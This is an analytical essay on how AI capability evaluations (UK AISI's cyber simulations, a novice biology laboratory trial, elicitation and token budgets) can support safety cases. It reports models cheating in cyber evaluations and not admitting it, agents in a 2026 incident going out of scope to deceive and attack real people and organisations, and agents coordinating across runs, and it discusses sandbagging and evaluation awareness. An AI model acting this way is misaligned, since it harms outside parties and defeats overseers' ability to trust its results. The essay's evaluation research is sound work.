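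In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, completed an average of 16 steps over ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. If those three runs account for 32 steps each, the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. An average can therefore hide whether a model sometimes finishes the attack, which is the difference that matters most.

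In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version from the same model's development, finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

UK AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The institute did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems because the simulation had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered alerts.

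### Placing the result in the argument

The following is an illustration, and not a case that Anthropic, UK AISI or anyone else has made. Suppose that a developer wanted to use Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps to support this claim: *even without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 cannot enable a technical non-expert to take over a small company network after gaining initial access.*

"The Last Ones" differs from the risk model in the template's example. The target in the example is critical infrastructure, but "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network, which the template would normally class as a "soft target". The simulation also tests a model working alone, so it can stand in for a non-expert with an AI agent only if the person has little to do besides starting the agent.

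The table shows how much of the argument the April report would supply by itself.

| Part of the argument | What the developer needs | What the April report contains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk and deployment setting | A definition of acceptable risk, and who will have access to the model | Nothing on either | Empty |
| Novel attacks | Monitoring, a revision procedure and an emergency plan | Nothing, since these are the developer's responsibility | Empty |
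| Risk model | An actor, a method and a target, with reasons for choosing them | A method and a target, but no particular actor | Partly filled |
| Proxy task | A testable task linked to the risk model | A 32-step attack on a simulated network | Filled |
| Threshold | A score that separates non-experts from apprentices | An estimate of 20 human hours, but no human scores by skill level and no threshold | Empty |
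| Adequacy of the task | Evidence that failure in the test predicts failure in a real attack | A list of differences between the simulation and real networks | Partly filled |
| Test setup | Every relevant way in which the attacker could use the model | Automated attempts only | Partly filled |
| Result | Scores and the conditions of the test | Average steps, number of attempts and token budget | Filled |
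| Check on the result | An independent review or second analysis | Testing by a body outside the developer, but no separate review of its work | Partly filled |
| Ordinary elicitation | Evidence that more effort would not have helped much | A large budget, with scores still rising as it grew | Partly filled, but the evidence counts against the claim |
| Sandbagging | Evidence that the model did not underperform deliberately | Nothing | Empty |

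UK AISI wrote the report to describe what the models can do, so the gaps are not mistakes in its work. Whoever wants to use the result in a safety case needs to fill them.

The missing threshold is the most serious gap. Readers can't tell from the April report whether 16 steps is a reassuring score, because a non-expert without AI might complete two steps of the simulation or twelve. If a non-expert would complete only two, Opus 4.6 would be giving them a great deal of help even though it never finished the attack.

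A small obstacle can also be the reason for a partial score. Mythos Preview did not complete UK AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The institute warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck on ordinary IT sections. The result might have been very different if a person had helped the model past those sections. An automated test with human hints would reveal this, unlike a test of the model alone.

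UK AISI's CTF results are closer to the template's example, and they weigh against an inability claim. According to UC Today, a trade publication, Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice-level challenges, and Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models performed similarly. Mythos Preview also succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

A reviewer still can't determine from these percentages whether a model crossed the template's threshold. UK AISI uses "apprentice" for people with less than a year of experience, while the template uses it for people with one to three years. Measuring a model's success on tasks designed for apprentices is also different from comparing its scores with those of apprentices. However, a developer whose model solves most expert-level tasks would struggle to argue that the model gives a data analyst no useful help.

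### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Mythos Preview's three completed attacks refute any claim that it can't take over a network like the simulated one. Poor prompts, a small budget or too few attempts wouldn't weaken this evidence, because better testing could only have revealed more ability. The 30% success rate is enough to refute a claim of inability, and an attacker may be able to try again. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

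A success has to be genuine to count as evidence of ability. UK AISI found that every model it examined for cheating tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. A model might appear to have completed a difficult task when it had exploited a weakness in the test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so someone has to monitor the runs before treating a success as proof of ability.

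A success also refutes only the claim it contradicts. Mythos Preview might still be unable to attack a well-defended power grid. But the developer can no longer support that conclusion with the easy argument that the model can't even attack a small, undefended company network.

Opus 4.6's failure to finish the attack is much harder to use as evidence. It supports an inability claim only if the task, threshold, test setup and elicitation were all adequate, and there is specific evidence that the elicitation was not. UK AISI found that models kept making progress as it increased their token budgets, across the whole range it tested. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a model may fail a problem it could have solved with a larger budget. UK AISI saw a similar effect on a smaller scale with GPT-5.5. Under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model failed at least one attempt at one of the six longest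 tasks in the institute's CTF-style set. Without the limit, it solved that task on every attempt.

"Cooling Tower" shows how quickly a model's failure can become outdated as evidence. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete the simulation. In May, a newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. This does not prove that the earlier version had the ability all along, since the two versions differ. But a safety case that applied the April result to Mythos Preview in general would have been wrong within weeks.

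Barrett and colleagues describe ways to measure how much a result should change a reviewer's mind. If *P(C)* is the probability of a claim before the evidence and *P(C | E)* is its probability afterwards, then one simple measure of the weight of the evidence is

*P(C | E) − P(C)*.

For example, suppose that a reviewer is 80% sure beforehand that a model lacks a skill. A model without the skill always fails the test, but a model with the skill also fails 40% of the time because the test is imperfect. If the model fails, the probability that it lacks the skill becomes

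0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.91.

Suppose a reviewer believes there is an 80% chance that a model lacks a certain capability. In this hypothetical example, the model's failure on a test raises that probability by 11 percentage points, to 91%, while a genuine success would have reduced it to zero. Even when a safety case cites a failed test, most of the confidence in its conclusion can therefore come from what the reviewer already believed.

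A further test adds the most evidence when it could expose a problem that the first one missed. Repeating "The Last Ones" with the same tools would have the same weaknesses as the original attempts. An experiment in which non-experts attack the network with the model's help could go wrong in different ways, so if they also failed, the result would strengthen the inability claim more than another failed repeat would.

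### How confident can a reviewer be?

The argument about Opus 4.6 depends on at least five side-claims. The risk model, the task, the threshold, the test setup and the elicitation must all be adequate. Suppose that a reviewer considers each of these 90% likely to be true, and that they are independent. The probability that all five are true is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Five claims that each seem quite safe give an argument that holds only 59% of the time.

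The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the five claims are independent. The probability would be 90% if they always held or failed together, and 50% if no two could fail at the same time. The result is also the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the model is safe. If the threshold was badly chosen, the model may still lack the ability, but the developer hasn't shown this.

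Barrett and colleagues tried such a calculation for the cyber template. Their figure of about 99.3% for each component comes from the branch on novel attacks, and they did not calculate one for the branch that contains the capability tests. The fragment they used had a hypothetical top-level claim that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It allowed one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown.

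They assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for these three claims, and similar values to the side-claims. Multiplying these gave an overall confidence of only 20%. They also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to more than 100%, so the confidence was zero. Neither result describes a real developer, since the inputs were made up. But 80% or 90% is hardly pessimistic for a prediction about how a company will behave in an emergency.

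Barrett and colleagues also ran into a problem that better numbers wouldn't solve. The template relies on monitoring for novel attacks because nobody can assess them in advance. But Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from any doubt that remains. If the doubt is whether monitoring would catch a novel attack in time, the developer has to estimate the likelihood and severity of an attack that nobody understands yet.

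Readers have good reason not to take the overall percentage too literally. Both methods give thorough cases lower scores, because each additional uncertain claim reduces the total, even one added to make the reasoning clearer. Neither method accounts for connections between claims. For instance, the same team and budget might support the monitoring and the shutdown, so a staff shortage could weaken both.

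People who work on safety cases are also mostly sceptical of calculating confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of it and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute figures carry little significance and recommend using them for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues propose collecting the input probabilities from a panel of language models, which would make the calculation easier for other people to repeat and check. However, a repeated calculation can still produce the same wrong answer.

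Comparisons seem useful, especially for deciding which doubt to investigate first. In the novel-attack example, Barrett and colleagues considered the effect of refuting each of two defeaters. Showing that monitoring was fast enough would raise one input from 60% to 85%, which increases the product by about 42%. Showing that staff would follow the shutdown plan under pressure would raise another input from 80% to 90%, which increases the product by 12.5%. Other things being equal, the developer should investigate the monitoring first.

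The same reasoning can guide work on the Opus 4.6 illustration. Suppose the reviewer is 90% sure of each of four side-claims but only 30% sure that the threshold is adequate, because there are no human scores. The probability that the argument holds is then about 20%. Improving the elicitation until the reviewer is 99% sure of that side-claim would raise the probability to about 22%. Having non-experts and apprentices attempt the simulation might raise confidence in the threshold to 90%, which would raise the probability to 59%.

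## Do the tests measure the danger in question?

Testers build a proxy task by removing whatever makes the real act harmful, slow or expensive. A practice network has no owner who could lose data, and a biology quiz needs no laboratory. These changes make testing possible, but each also means a result might not carry over to the real harm. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that scores allow statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set. It is much less clear how far a capability carries over to another context. A model that solves 60% of 200 practice problems will probably solve about 60% of the next 200, but its success rate against a hospital's network can't be calculated from those scores.

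In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the test settings. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another non-profit, still considers evaluations some of the industry's best evidence about safety.

### Matching a task to a route to harm

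A reviewer can first compare a test with the risk model by writing out the steps an attacker would take, marking the ones the test covers, and checking whether the simulated user resembles the attacker. In its 2024 guidance, UK AISI recommends using prompts that reflect users' inexperience when testing how much a model helps novices, perhaps by copying them from recorded conversations. Well-phrased questions from a biologist would instead measure how much the model helps biologists.

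UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area is not enough to show that the model would be of little help in the others. In its guidance, UK AISI also asks testers to cover the different kinds of help a model can give, such as specialist skills or faster work through automation.

Even a test that appears to match the danger closely needs checking, by experts or by experiments with human participants. Experts can spot a missing step quickly and cheaply, but their predictions about how people will perform can be far off, as a biology trial published in 2026 showed.

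### Hacking exercises, simulated networks and real ones

A player in a capture-the-flag exercise knows, unlike a real attacker, that the system has a weakness and that there is a hidden string to find. A simulated network such as "The Last Ones" also requires the player to chain many steps together, but its designers have still made sure that a route to the goal exists.

An attack on a defended company network also involves people. Security staff may notice the attack and shut it down, and employees may be tricked or may report something odd. A company can authorise a test attack on its own systems, but the result would cover only one network and one security team.

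| Setting | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated exercise | A clear result for a particular skill | Choosing a target, chaining steps, avoiding detection |
| Simulated network | Many steps across several machines | Active defenders (in "The Last Ones"), ordinary employees, unplanned changes |
| Defended real network | Detection, response and human behaviour | Other organisations' defences, and any method too harmful to authorise |

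More realistic tests can make failures harder to explain. When a model fails an isolated exercise, testers know which skill to examine, but a failure on a real network could come from a lack of skill, an alert defender or a server that happened to be offline. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents together, introduces more sources of variation at each step. UK AISI's 2024 guidance left open whether to put more effort into narrow tasks or into larger, open-ended ones. A safety case probably needs both, with the narrow tests helping to explain the results of the broad ones.

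### Internet access in UK AISI's tests

Attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and contact people. A test that denies a model internet access may miss part of the danger, but a model with access can reach people who never agreed to take part in the test.

UK AISI ran into this problem in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. The institute ended the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no evidence of resulting harm.

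Agents went out of scope partly because of how the test was set up. UK AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use it, as OpenAI also notes in its account. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. Those runs were therefore a poor measure of the skill the task was designed to test. The faulty prompt does not explain every case, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

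The technology writer Simon Willison was most surprised that UK AISI had run the agents without network restrictions. The institute says all its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. It had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs, and reassessed the design of its tests and test environments.

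Companies disagree about how much such controls reduce realism. Irregular tests models for AI developers and has had an incident of its own. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that threat scenarios "lose fidelity" without controlled internet access, though Irregular sells realistic tests and so has a commercial interest in the answer. By contrast, Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", and has built an offline collection of stored web pages for its agents.

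Each position seems reasonable for some tests. Stored documentation and approved tools are probably enough to test whether a model can find a flaw in a given program, but they are not enough if the risk model involves researching a target online or deceiving its staff. A developer could simulate the staff, but would then need evidence that the simulated staff react as real staff do. Otherwise, the safety case should state that the test did not cover deceiving staff.

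Monitoring can also make test scores hard to compare. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, introduced a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Suppose that a model would complete an attack in 6 of 20 runs (30%) without a monitor, but the monitor ends 5 runs early, including 3 that would have succeeded. The success rate falls to 15% if the interrupted runs count as failures, or 20% if they are left out. If the model's predecessor was tested without the monitor, a reader who sees only the final scores might wrongly conclude that the new model is less capable.

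Testers can reduce this problem by reporting interrupted runs separately and by running some older models in the new environment. UK AISI was doing something similar when the incident occurred, running the same models on two simulated networks. Running the same models under the old and new controls would show how much of any score change comes from the environment.

### Real incidents as a check

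The incidents of 2026 also gave evaluators some unplanned evidence about real targets. In Irregular's case, the fictional company name in a test matched a real website, and several models broke into the site, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular says that the site lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily exploit it. In UK AISI's incident, the most serious attempts failed, and one of the main reasons was that a person reviewing the agent's work became suspicious. The institute said the margin was narrow in several cases.

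These outcomes fit UK AISI's earlier conclusion from simulations that models could take over weakly defended systems, but that their ability against good defences remained uncertain. They can't provide a success rate, because nobody designed the attacks as trials or chose the targets to be representative. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne also warns in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that there may be victims nobody knows about. A developer who cites an absence of known incidents as evidence of safety would have to explain who was looking for them.

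### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, the main doubt about proxy tasks is whether a model that answers questions well can help an untrained person do hands-on laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were turned off.

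Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The investigators set the goals but supplied no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

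The main outcome, chosen before the trial began, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Few people in either group completed all three.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
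| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (*P* = 0.025) |
| Core sequence, pooled estimate | | | 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial because so few people had finished the core sequence. It combines results from all five tasks and allows for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. It gives an 85.5% probability that language models help at least a little with a typical task of this kind. This result deserves some caution because the analysis was chosen after the fact, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

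### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

The difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time, which is not the same as a 76% probability of no uplift.

There were so few successes that two more completions in the group with language models would have put that group ahead. The interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models more than doubling it.

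Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Measures of partial progress also suggested some benefit. The group with language models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish if given longer, though the trial can't show that.

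An inability argument needs evidence that uplift is below a threshold, so a reviewer should look at the top of the interval, not at whether the difference was significant. If a developer treats a doubling of novices' success rate as dangerous, the trial could not show that uplift is below that threshold, because the pooled interval for a typical task reaches 2.62. The trial would support a claim that the models did not triple the success rate, but only for similar tasks, users and models.

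A ratio also doesn't show how many people are involved. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% success rate by the pooled estimate of 1.32 gives about 8.7%, or 21 more successes per 1,000 people who try. The top of that estimate's interval, 2.35, would give about 89 more. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much harm each person could do, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

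### The contrast with written tests

Written tests from the same period gave much more dramatic results. UK AISI reported that models first reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and exceeded it by up to 60% by 2025. In the institute's study of virus-recovery protocols, models greatly improved novices' odds of success, but the novices only had to produce a document, whereas Hong and colleagues asked participants to produce the result itself.

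Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, and both could be true. The first is that the written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. Specialists write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people can learn things from watching a procedure that they can't learn from text.

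The other explanation is that the participants did not use the models as well as they could have. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to help.

A model's tools can also change whether it scores above or below a baseline. In the first joint test by the American and British institutes in 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below human experts on biological research questions, but above them in some cases when it had bioinformatics tools, as FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports.

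Because of this gap, a high score on a written test does not establish for a safety case that a model gives novices much practical help. The trial also offers only limited reassurance, because its models are more than a year old and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate worst-case risk. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some tasks, so a real attempt would involve obstacles that the participants did not face.

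### Thresholds and human baselines

In the 2024 joint test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Neither figure means much without human scores on the same tasks, and the same is true of Opus 4.6's average in "The Last Ones".

UK AISI describes a way to set capability thresholds using studies with human participants. First, a risk model identifies a capability that would remove a barrier for attackers. The studies then compare how people perform with and without AI, which shows what level of model capability should cause concern. Testers can then track the capability with cheaper automated tests. This works only as long as the automated score still predicts how much the model helps people, so someone has to repeat the human studies from time to time.

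The design of the baseline can determine whether a model scores above it. UK AISI lists several choices that testers have to make, including participants' internet access, time limit, incentives and expertise. Suppose that apprentices solve 40% of a set of tasks in an afternoon and 70% in two weeks. A model that solves 55% is above the first baseline and below the second. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, attackers have several weeks, so the longer baseline would be the right one for that risk model.

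Small samples add uncertainty. If 8 of 20 apprentices solve a task, the observed rate is 40%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. A developer who sets the threshold at exactly 40% is treating a rough estimate as precise. Setting it at the bottom of the interval would be safer.

Asking experts to estimate the baseline, instead of paying people to attempt the tasks, can produce errors large enough to change the conclusion of a safety case. In a companion study to the biology trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence with the internet and 27% with models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Growing cells was easier than the investigators had expected, while assembling DNA and producing a virus were harder. Expert judgement is still useful for choosing tasks.

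Even the definition of success involves judgement. After the trial had ended, but before they knew which group each participant was in, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that participants had to produce to pass. The timing protected the comparison between the groups, but the 5.2% and 6.6% success rates still depend on the pass mark. A developer who wants to reuse those figures as a baseline must therefore check that the pass mark suits the risk model.

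### Combined skills, scale and new attacks

Testing one skill at a time can overstate or understate the danger. Suppose an attack has five stages and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time when tested separately. If the stages are independent, it completes the whole attack only 33% of the time. But a model that can try another route after a failure might do much better, and separate tests would not show this. The biology trial has a similar gap because participants performed the steps as separate tasks and never combined them into a complete project.

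Several agents working together can also do things that a test of one agent would miss. In UK AISI's incident, the runs were supposed to be separate attempts at the same challenge, but an agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used material it had left behind.

A success rate alone can hide the danger that comes from scale. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. Suppose that criminals make 10 attempts a month and succeed in 20% of them, which gives two successes. If they used a model that made 1,000 attempts a month and succeeded in 5% of them, they would have 50 successes, and the harm would be 25 times as great despite the lower success rate. To test for this, evaluators need to record the time and cost of each attempt along with its result, and the developer needs to estimate how many targets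 are within reach.

Testing for new forms of attack is harder still. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues noted that language models had not yet led to any novel cyberattacks and regarded the possibility as speculative. The behaviour that UK AISI saw in July 2026 used familiar kinds of deception, but the institute wrote that it had not anticipated the behaviour's extent or severity. Open-ended testing can help, such as what UK AISI calls goal-based probing, where an expert gives the model a broad aim, like making a lot of money, and explores how far it gets. This may reveal a route that nobody had listed, but it takes a lot of human effort and can't show that no other routes exist.

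### Easier tasks as a safety margin

Defenders of inability arguments have a good reply to many of these objections, which is that a developer doesn't need to imitate an attack perfectly if it can show that the model fails at a much easier task that the attack requires. Such precursor tasks are also cheaper and safer to run. For example, a model that can't find a simple, known flaw when given a description of it is unlikely to find a complex, unknown one, even if the test software is unrealistic.

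The reply works only if the attack really does require the precursor skill. A developer can be wrong in two ways: the model may have the skill despite failing the test, or an attacker may be able to manage without it. The probability that the argument fails is at most the sum of the two:

*P*(argument fails) ≤ *P*(model has the skill) + *P*(attacker can do without it).

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a measurement error at 2% and the chance of a mistaken risk model at 10%. The chance of at least one of these is at most 12%. Making the test easier or setting a lower threshold might reduce the first number to almost nothing, but the second would stay at 10%, because neither change corrects a mistaken risk model. For example, a model's failure to find software flaws is little reassurance if the attacker can buy a stolen password.

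The test must also give the model at least as much help as an attacker could, and the "easy" task must be easy for models as well as for people. The claim that a test meets these conditions is easiest to defend when the model fails several different precursor tasks by a wide margin.

As models improve, they pass the convenient precursor tests, and developers can no longer cite failure on those tests as evidence of safety. In 2024, a developer could cite a leading model's failure on nearly two thirds of apprentice-level cyber tasks. By 2026, the leading models solved most of them. The same has happened with expert-level biology questions. Developers then have to use harder and more realistic tests, which cost more and leave a smaller margin between the ability tested and the ability to cause harm.

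The biology trial shows how hard it can be to tell whether such a test is conservative. Its tasks were easier than a real project, as a precursor test requires. But its participants had little training with the models and only eight weeks to work, so a determined attacker might get more help than they did. To use a similar trial as a precursor test, a developer could keep the simplified tasks but train the participants thoroughly, give them current models and allow them more time. If the uplift were still small, with a narrow enough interval, the simplified tasks would support the safety case.

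## Does failing a test show that a model lacks a capability?

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing may only mean that the testers did not bring it out. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can therefore set only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Testers have no principled way to know when they have elicited everything a model can do, and better prompts, tools or training might turn a failure into a success.

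GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, succeeded 5% of the time on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. A research project called Naptime then built better software around the same model, and the model's success rate rose to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several. It would have been badly wrong to cite the 5% result as evidence that the model couldn't exploit these flaws.

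Partial skills are also hard to interpret, because a model that can almost do each part of a task might learn the rest from material a user puts in the prompt.

### When a failure can support an upper bound

A safety case about misuse needs an upper bound on what a particular attacker could get out of a model, not on the most the model could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish this bound if they are better at elicitation than attackers. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not nation states, and the advantage mostly disappears if someone publishes or steals the weights.

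Goemans and colleagues build this reply into their cyber template. At the most demanding level, testers revise the prompts, tools and training on a practice set of tasks until no avoidable failures remain and further work brings little improvement. A conservative threshold then allows for whatever they missed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends testing for skill levels within a margin of the critical one.

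It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. UK AISI raised one model's score on its cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points with two weeks of work, but the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo would have exceeded almost any margin. A developer should probably base the margin on measured gains from elicitation on similar tasks, and make it larger if those gains vary widely.

METR estimated that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was between 75 and 350 minutes. It judged the model to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessors in terms of automating AI research and replicating outside human control, partly because OpenAI had made no risky changes to the model's design or training. If a harm requires weeks of skilled work, an upper estimate of under six hours is reassuring even though nobody knows the model's true maximum.

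The reply therefore seems right for attackers with modest skills and money, as long as the weights are secure. It is much weaker for a model that acts on its own, because such a model might use abilities no tester has found. Developers also need to specify which attackers they have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one company with linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but notes that the company didn't explain what resources it assumed.

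A score can be misleadingly low for at least seven reasons:

| Cause | What the evaluator can do | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts or tools | Read the records of failed runs, fix avoidable failures and try other tools | What the testers tried, how much each change helped and why they stopped |
| Small computing budget | Raise the budget until the score stops rising | The score at each budget, and the number of runs and answers allowed |
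| Refusals | Test a version without safeguards | Which version the testers used, and how many runs ended in a refusal |
| No further training | Train the model on solved examples, more than once | The data and computing power used, and the result of every training run |
| Faulty tests | Have experts check the tasks that models keep failing | How many tasks the experts checked and how many were faulty |
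| Sandbagging | Try the elicitation methods on a model known to be hiding an ability | How often the methods recovered that ability |
| Evaluation awareness | Read the model's reasoning and vary how much the task looks like a test | Signs that the model recognised the test, and any conclusions the testers limited as a result |

### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

UK AISI gives its testers an elicitation checklist that covers glaring failures, proper tool use and prompting techniques that might raise the score. METR (2024) says active elicitation also helps outside evaluators catch a developer who has adjusted a model so that it fails the particular tasks in a test but keeps most of the underlying ability.

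McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the computing budget matters by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. The effect depended heavily on the benchmark:

- On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average.
- On Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert-level questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens also added about 12 points.
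- On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that testers already run with up to 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points.
- On UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

The Decoder reports that about 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only when models could use more than 10 million tokens. Long tasks are the first to exhaust a fixed token budget, so a low limit hides success on the tasks most like a real attack. UK AISI found that no model could finish "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

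Very low limits on answer length can produce even larger errors. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, scored 19.5% on school mathematics problems when its answers were limited to 192 tokens. It scored 78% with a limit of 768 tokens, which gave it room to finish its reasoning.

To check whether a budget was large enough, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score *y* at the full budget *B* with the score at half of it:

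*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

*g* is the growth in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if *g* is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. If a model's score rose from 40% to 43% over the last doubling, *g* would be about 10, and the developer could not present 43% as even an approximate ceiling.

A score that stops rising with a larger budget doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit either. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, larger budgets for a single run added only 0.3 points. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten runs, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, counting a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. An attacker could get the same benefit only if they could tell which of the ten answers was right. That is often easy in hacking, where the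 attack either works or doesn't, and much harder with advice on a laboratory procedure.

More computing power does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, increased with spending, but extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive security. Agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had missed the key piece of information. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of budget for each kind of task. They also have to repeat the work for new models, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, so a limit that was ample for last year's model may be too low for its successor.

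### Refusals and further training

Testers can avoid most of the confusion caused by refusals if the developer gives them a version of the model without safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), OpenAI gave METR both the final version and one called "railfree". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should publish results for both versions. It says the second result helps a company plan for more capable models, even if a safety case needs to show only that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards work.

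Fine-tuning, or further training on solved examples, is one of the strongest ways to elicit an ability, but it can also lower a score. In the study of output format, fine-tuning a larger Qwen model seemed to raise its mathematics score from 1% to 14% under the 192-token limit. With the longer limit, the original model scored 24% and the fine-tuned one 14.5%. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer briefly, so it did better only when long answers didn't fit. A developer who reports that fine-tuning didn't reveal any hidden ability should therefore also show that it didn't damage the model.

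Fine-tuning also requires examples of success. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Fine-tuning can therefore support a claim about known methods much better than a claim about new ones.

### Faulty tests

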